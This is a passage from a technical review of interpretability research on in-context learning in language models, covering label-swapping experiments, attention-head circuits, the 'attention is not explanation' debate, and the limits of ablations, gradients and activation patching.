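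The models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the search for heads examined only the end of the prompt. Removing a head may therefore have changed that reasoning as well as how the model first read the demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared ten of the top 20 susceptible heads but only four of the top 20 vulnerability heads, so the late phase may depend less on the particular task.

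### Separating the demonstrations from word meaning

Gao and Gao measured how strongly each source of information affects the answer. They wrote prompts with twelve demonstrations whose labels named the classes, such as "animal" and "food", then swapped those two words throughout. For both versions, they calculated the margin using the label supported by the demonstrations as the correct answer.

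Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows word meaning. With natural labels the two work together, and with swapped labels they oppose each other:

natural margin = R + P
swapped margin = R − P

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats:

R = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87
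P = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52

When the labels are swapped, the demonstrations and the words' meaning have almost equal and opposite effects, so the margin is close to zero. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results. A model can therefore have a small margin with swapped labels even when it uses the demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, the demonstrations had a stronger effect with swapped labels than with arbitrary symbols, where the whole margin was 1.62 nats.

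The split assumes that R and P are the same size in both prompts. If swapped labels also make the demonstrations harder to read, as Cho and colleagues' results suggest they might, the formula includes part of that loss in P. Suppose the demonstrations contribute 3 nats with natural labels but only 2 with swapped ones, and word meaning contributes 2 nats in both. The margins would be 5 and 0, and the formula would give 2.5 for both R and P, overstating the role of word meaning.

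Gao and Gao conclude that P comes from outside the reader circuit. When they removed most of the feed-forward blocks, the margin fell by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with symbols. But the natural-label margin was about three times as large to begin with, so the proportional loss was similar. The difference in nats is therefore weak evidence that word meaning depends especially on those blocks.

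### The balance in larger models

Gao and Gao repeated the measurements in four sizes of Qwen3. All figures except the ratio are in nats.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with swapped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| R (demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P (word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
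| P divided by R | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Summed effect of heads that suppress P | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

In the smallest model, the influences of word meaning and the demonstrations cancel out, so the two swapped labels are about equally probable. In the 8B model, the label that the demonstrations support is nearly three times as probable as the other. The influence of the demonstrations grows faster with model size than that of word meaning, which doesn't weaken.

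Gao and Gao attribute the change to two groups of heads. The readers strengthen R, and other heads reduce the effect of word meaning. Gao and Gao found the second group by removing heads one at a time and measuring how much P rose. The last row of the table comes from this test.

That row rises with the swapped-label margin, but so does P. If the effects of single heads add up, removing all of these heads would raise P from 1.10 to 2.83 nats in the smallest model and from 2.85 to 6.88 in the largest. The heads would then cancel between 57% and 61% of the word-meaning signal at every model size, with no upward trend. If so, the growth of R explains the shift better than stronger suppression does. Removing the whole group at once would be a better test, because the effects of single heads often don't add up.

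### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues found that it made PaLM better at using arbitrary labels but worse at following swapped ones. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6% with arbitrary labels. With swapped labels, none of the instruction-tuned PaLM models scored below random guessing, as a model that followed the swaps would. They concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both the ability to learn labels from examples and the use of word meaning, but strengthens the use of word meaning more.

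In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that R and P grew more evenly. R rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and P from 2.52 to 6.75, so the ratio of P to R rose only from 0.88 to 0.92. The natural-label margin reached about 14 nats, but the swapped-label margin was still only about 0.55 nats. A model that simply became more confident in all its answers would show much the same pattern.

The reader circuit also still worked after instruction tuning. When Gao and Gao kept only the 189 heads they had identified in the base model, the instruction-tuned model retained 79% of R, compared with none when they kept a random set of the same size. They had predicted that only P would rise.

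The results for PaLM and Qwen aren't directly comparable, because the models were trained differently and one study measured accuracy while the other measured margins. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 also belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models, yet it followed swapped labels better than any PaLM model. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always make a model rely on the meaning of its labels.

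### Whether small models can follow swapped labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override the meaning of labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in eight models. An answer counts towards this rate only if it matches both the true label and the swapped label. Swapping makes the two labels different, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero for any model.

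Accuracy in the same experiments is more informative. This table shows accuracy on film reviews, measured against the true labels, as the number of demonstrations with swapped labels increases.

| Model | One (%) | Two (%) | Four (%) | Eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
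| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

With eight demonstrations, the base Llama model gave the swapped label in 62.6% of its valid answers. Its accuracy was still falling steeply at that point, and Wei and colleagues had used four times as many demonstrations for two-class tasks. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which supports the labels' ordinary meaning. Gao and Gao's prompts had no such instruction, and Qwen3-8B favoured the swapped labels after twelve demonstrations.

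Some small models can at least partly follow swapped labels, while others, such as Gemma-3-4B, mostly keep to the labels' ordinary meaning. The larger Gemma model followed the swapped labels more than the smaller one, in line with the trend in Qwen3. But the 8B Llama model followed them more than the 12B Gemma model, so training matters as well as size. Gao and Gao measured R and P only in models of up to 8 billion parameters, far below PaLM's 540 billion, so the balance between the same groups of heads may not explain how the largest models follow swapped labels.

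## When does an attention pattern count as an explanation?

An attention pattern shows where a head reads. It helps explain an answer only if other evidence shows that the answer depends on where the head reads and what it copies from there. The studies described so far get that evidence from gradients, ablations and patches, each of which can also mislead.

### The dispute over attention heatmaps

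The question is older than research on ICL. In the late 2010s, many text classifiers used a recurrent network, which processes words in order, followed by a single attention layer that combined the results into a prediction. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heatmap over the words to show why the model made its prediction.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if an attention heatmap explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. In most of the paper's tests, neither held reliably.

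Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In a recurrent network, τ was about 0.4 for film reviews and 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler model that encoded each word separately, it was 0.69 and 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the difference, because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others.

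They then searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words largely determine the prediction and changing the weights did change it.

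Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On news topics, the model's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned weights.

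Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether learned attention weights identify useful words by using the weights in a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. They also trained a model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, and ran the same test on those weights.

| Weights used by the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
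|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, and the alternative weights matched them only on the anaemia dataset. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter, although this doesn't show that the original model's predictions depend on it.

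Later work left the dispute partly open. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that a model trained to attend differently did not do so when answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a very different attention pattern could also be a valid explanation, and that researchers can't tell whether it is without knowing which explanations are plausible for the text.

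### Which objections apply to ICL

The objection about mixed information applies fully to transformers, because a label token's vector also holds information from the text before it. But the usual claim in ICL studies is that a head reads the vector stored at "Positive", whereas the old heatmaps were taken to show that the word itself caused the answer. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention correlates more strongly with the importance of such intermediate vectors than with the importance of the input words.

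The objection about alternative weights applies only partly. Changing the weights in one head of a large language model may have little effect because some of the hundreds of other heads have similar functions. But when Sun and colleagues swapped the attention on the two labels in twenty heads of Mistral-7B, most of the model's answers became wrong, so the answers did depend on where those heads attended.

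### Large weights with small contributions

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that attention weights alone can give the wrong picture of what a head reads. A head's output is the sum of a vector from each position:

contribution of a position = α · f(x)

Each position contributes αf(x) to a head's output, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector that the head's value and output matrices produce from that position. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the label "Positive", and their f(x) vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 2. The contributions then have lengths of 0.12 and 0.40, so the label contributes over three times as much as the first token with a third of the attention.

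Kobayashi and colleagues found cases of this in BERT, a 12-layer model in which words can also attend to later words. Its heads attend heavily to the special markers that separate passages, but the vectors they copy from these markers are short. The correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the markers and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also copied shorter vectors from frequent words, though it did not consistently give those words less attention.

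In ICL, the difference between a token's attention weight and its effect on the answer matters most for attention sinks such as the first token. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales is better than using the weight alone. However, a long vector can still have no effect on the choice between "foo" and "bar" if it favours both equally, and a short one can matter if later heads are sensitive to it. Researchers also can't assume that attention to a sink has no effect, because in Qwen3-4B the information that the reader heads copy from the first token influences the answer.

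### Averages that hide opposing heads

Many attention maps average over all the heads in a layer, which can hide heads that attend to the same label but have opposite effects on the answer. Suppose two heads each put 0.4 of their attention on "foo", and one adds 0.15 nats to the margin while the other subtracts 0.15. The average attention on "foo" is 0.4, but together the heads have no effect on the margin.

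In the prompt that Gao and Gao traced layer by layer through Qwen3-4B, some of the heads attending to the matching labels near the end helped write the answer and some suppressed it. On a map of average attention, both would look like use of the demonstrations.

Similar averages can also hide large differences in a few heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. Averaged over heads, attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper warns that attention weights show how a model routes information and do not directly show what it uses.

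### Gradients and large changes

A saliency score estimates the effect of removing an attention link from the effect of changing it slightly. This estimate can be far too low when the model is confident. With two possible labels and a margin of M nats, the loss is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−M))

Suppose M is 6 and the entire margin comes from attention to one label token, in proportion to its weight. The loss is about 0.0025 nats, and it changes by about the same amount for each nat of margin. The saliency is therefore 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015 nats. But removing the link would reduce the margin to zero and raise the loss by about 0.69 nats, almost 50 times the increase estimated by the saliency.

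Within a single prompt, the model's confidence scales all the saliency scores equally, so it doesn't change how the links rank. But an average over many prompts gives more weight to those where the model was unsure, which may not be the ones where it used the demonstrations best.

A larger change inside a model can even have the opposite effect of a smaller one. When Gao and Gao doubled the outputs of three reader heads in Qwen3-4B, the margin with rare-word labels rose by 0.40 nats. Multiplying the outputs by eight lowered the margin by 0.56 nats, whereas a linear effect would have raised it by 2.80. A gradient can't predict such a reversal because it describes only the slope at the model's normal activations.

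### Attention to a token that stores something else

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's tool for studying attention heads on a wide range of text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", although nothing about the word "a" explains this.

The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned a Zambian charity called Chikumbuso. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the charity's name and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head tends to link places that don't belong together, so it matched "Ivory Coast" with the stored information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

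Label tokens present the same problem. A head that attends to "foo" could be responding to the token itself, to the class of the sentence before it, or to its place in the prompt, and the attention map looks the same in each case. A researcher has to change one of these while keeping the others fixed to tell them apart, as Gao and Gao did when they replaced a demonstration's sentence but kept its label.

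### A patch that cannot fail

Interventions can also produce impressive results that reveal nothing about the model. In the patch described earlier, for example, Gao and Gao exchanged the labels in a prompt and patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer.

Call the source of the patched keys and values prompt A, and the prompt that receives them prompt B. The two differ only in their label tokens, so any transformer would give A's answer after the patch:

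1. Before the first layer, every position other than the labels has the same vector in both prompts.
2. If these positions still have A's vectors when they enter a layer, their queries are A's. The keys and values they read are also A's, including the patched ones at the labels. The attention block therefore adds what it would add in A.
3. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so its output there is also the same as in A.
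4. This repeats in every layer, so the final position ends with A's vector and gives A's answer.

The argument doesn't depend on training. The reviewer who pointed this out to Gao and Gao also confirmed it on transformers with random weights. The patch is useful only for checking the code.

A patch is informative only if it could have failed. Patching only some layers, or values without keys, meets this condition. Copying the whole vector at the final position after the last layer cannot fail, because that vector determines the output scores in any transformer. Patches applied just before the last layer, such as Kim's test of individual pairs in layer 22 of 24, partly share this problem.

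### Whether the named heads are enough

Gao and Gao judge their circuit by three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit should be faithful (it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own), complete (it leaves out nothing important) and minimal (it contains nothing unnecessary).

The test of the circuit's faithfulness kept the outputs of its heads at the final position and replaced those of all the other heads. The result depended heavily on what replaced them. The table gives margins in nats for Qwen3-4B. "Matched prompt" means the head's output on another prompt with the same pair of labels.

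| Heads kept | Replacement for the others | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 67 circuit heads | Average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of the same size | Average over ordinary text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| None | Average over ordinary text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 circuit heads | Matched prompt | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | Matched prompt | 0.16 | −0.10 |
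| None | Matched prompt | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 circuit heads | Matched prompt | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Random set of the same size | Matched prompt | 0.16 | −0.09 |

When the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, keeping the circuit worked no better than keeping random heads or no heads. Gao and Gao think this replacement pushed the vector at the final position outside the range that later layers normally receive. When the replacement values came from matched prompts, 79 circuit heads preserved about half of the margin or slightly more, and random heads preserved almost none.

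A small mistake in matching changed the conclusion. The dataset stored each set of sentences twice, with different pairs of labels. Gao and Gao first took replacements from the next prompt in the list, which was often the same prompt with the other pair of labels, so the replacements already contained evidence for the right class. With symbol labels, the 79 heads then seemed to beat the full model by 0.49 nats. After the correction, they fell short of it by 0.28 nats.

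The larger set of 189 heads gave more than twice the full model's margin. A faithful circuit should match the model, not outperform it. Gao and Gao count the result as a success because the heads they removed mostly oppose the right answer, but those opposing heads are also part of how the model behaves.

The match was closer when the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food". Keeping only the 189 heads lowered the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations by 0.16 of 2.87 nats (95% interval from a drop of 0.71 to a rise of 0.38). Keeping only a random set of heads lowered it by 2.89 nats. When Gao and Gao used averages over matched prompts as replacements, the same part rose by 0.97 nats, so the choice of replacement still mattered.

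All these tests changed heads only at the final position and left the late feed-forward blocks in place. They show how well the circuit reads the labels after the model has stored the classes there as usual. The evidence for that earlier step comes from the patching experiments.

### Why there is no single minimal set

The model does not need every head in the circuit. Removing the single most important head from Qwen3-4B lowers the margin by only 0.14 nats, far less than removing twenty readers together.

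A researcher could still remove heads one by one until the margin fell below some threshold. But the remaining set would depend on the threshold and the order of removal, so other minimal sets would be possible. Gao and Gao also did not run the weaker test from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which checks whether a head becomes necessary after certain others are removed.

The effects of removing single heads also don't reliably add up. With rare-word labels, removing the heads outside the initial circuit in layers 22 and 23 one at a time lowered the margin by a total of 0.01 nats, while removing them together lowered it by 0.36 nats. Some heads that hurt the answer when the others were present stopped doing so once the others were gone. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore miss a group that matters, even if every head in the group is tested.

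### Heads with several roles

A name such as "reader head" describes what a head does on the prompts that researchers used to find it, and broader tests often reveal other behaviours. Luger and colleagues studied an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was already known to measure the width of a line of text. They found that the head also links the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", and joins the parts of long words. These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

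Another head was known for choosing the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were questions of this kind. It seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, including in dialogues and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

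Gao and Gao's label readers could be using a more general ability to find and copy relevant content. The evidence that they read matching labels in few-shot prompts would still hold, but the name "label reader" would be too narrow. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of the tool in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. It covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which makes it easier to check whether a head has a more general role.

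### When a high score is not enough

Researchers also name heads by scores, such as the induction score. Sabry and Belz tested whether raising this score improves ICL in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025). They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, inserting short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy, into some of the training text. They trained other models on natural text alone with the same computing budget.

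The copied sequences increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On standard benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.9% when trained with the copied sequences and 23.6% without them. These scores are low, so the benchmarks could have missed a modest benefit. But on simpler tests, such as choosing or capitalising words, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text.

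Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt ICL more than removing random heads, and the relative loss was greatest in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the other models' added training spread induction over more heads without making it more useful. A high score can therefore show that a head has an ability, but not how much the model relies on it.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

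Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers often treat as evidence for the same claim:

- Removing a head damages the answer.
- A classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
- Restoring the original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Moving the output to another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's task.

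Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short calculation tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head in the first layer seemed to identify whether a question required adding or subtracting times. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21.

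In a control, moving the output from another subtraction prompt raised the same answer by 1.34, so the head was carrying something broader about the prompt than the apparent transfer of "addition". In Quirke's main table, eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, and none of them passed the fourth.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head carries no description of the task. Quirke's method raised success from 27% to 80% when it transferred a known function vector to a prompt that left the task open, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task.

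The transfer test suits the summary account of in-context learning, in which a vector should carry the task from one prompt to another. It suits the lookup account less well, because a reader's output in a prompt with the labels foo and bar should not produce the right label in a prompt with the labels cat and dog. Testing either account also requires Quirke's kind of control, such as Gao and Gao's replacement of a sentence with another of the same class.

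### Replacing attention with a readable program

A description of an attention pattern should also predict the pattern on new text. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, gave a language model examples of each head's attention and asked it to write a Python program that reproduced the pattern from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

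overlap = Σ min(real weight, predicted weight) / Σ max(real weight, predicted weight)

They then replaced the real attention weights with the programs' predictions while the model was running. In three models, replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5% to 10% of the heads. Accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks held up until programs had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

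Many of the heads that were easiest to describe were also easy to remove. In GPT-2, deleting up to about half of the heads affected benchmark accuracy about as little as replacing them with programs. Many of the best-matched programs mainly attended to the first token. Hayes and colleagues found a clearer benefit in perplexity, where the programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

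The overlap score can also miss the part of a pattern that matters for ICL. Suppose a reader puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on the matching label. A program that always attends to the first token gets an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or 82%, although it puts no attention on the label. To describe the reader properly, the program would have to work out the class of each demonstration and of the test input. Even then it would explain only where the head attends, because the model's own value and output matrices still determine what the head copies.

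### What each method can show

The methods below are ordered from weakest to strongest evidence. An ablation needs to be compared with ablations of random heads or links. A controlled patch needs the same kind of comparison, as well as a change that keeps the class the same. It must also be a test that an untrained model could fail.

| Evidence | What it can show about a demonstration | What it leaves open |
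|---|---|---|
| Attention map | A head at the final position attended to the demonstration's label | Whether the head copied anything that affected the answer |
| Gradient map | A slight change in attention to that label would change the loss by about this much | What would happen without the link, or after several changes at once |
| Ablation | On these prompts, the answer depends on this head, group of heads or link | What information it carries; a lack of effect could mean that other heads do the same work |
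| Controlled patch | This activation passes on a known change, such as the class of the demonstration's text, and moves the answer by a measured amount | Whether it does the same in other tasks, and which other routes the model uses |
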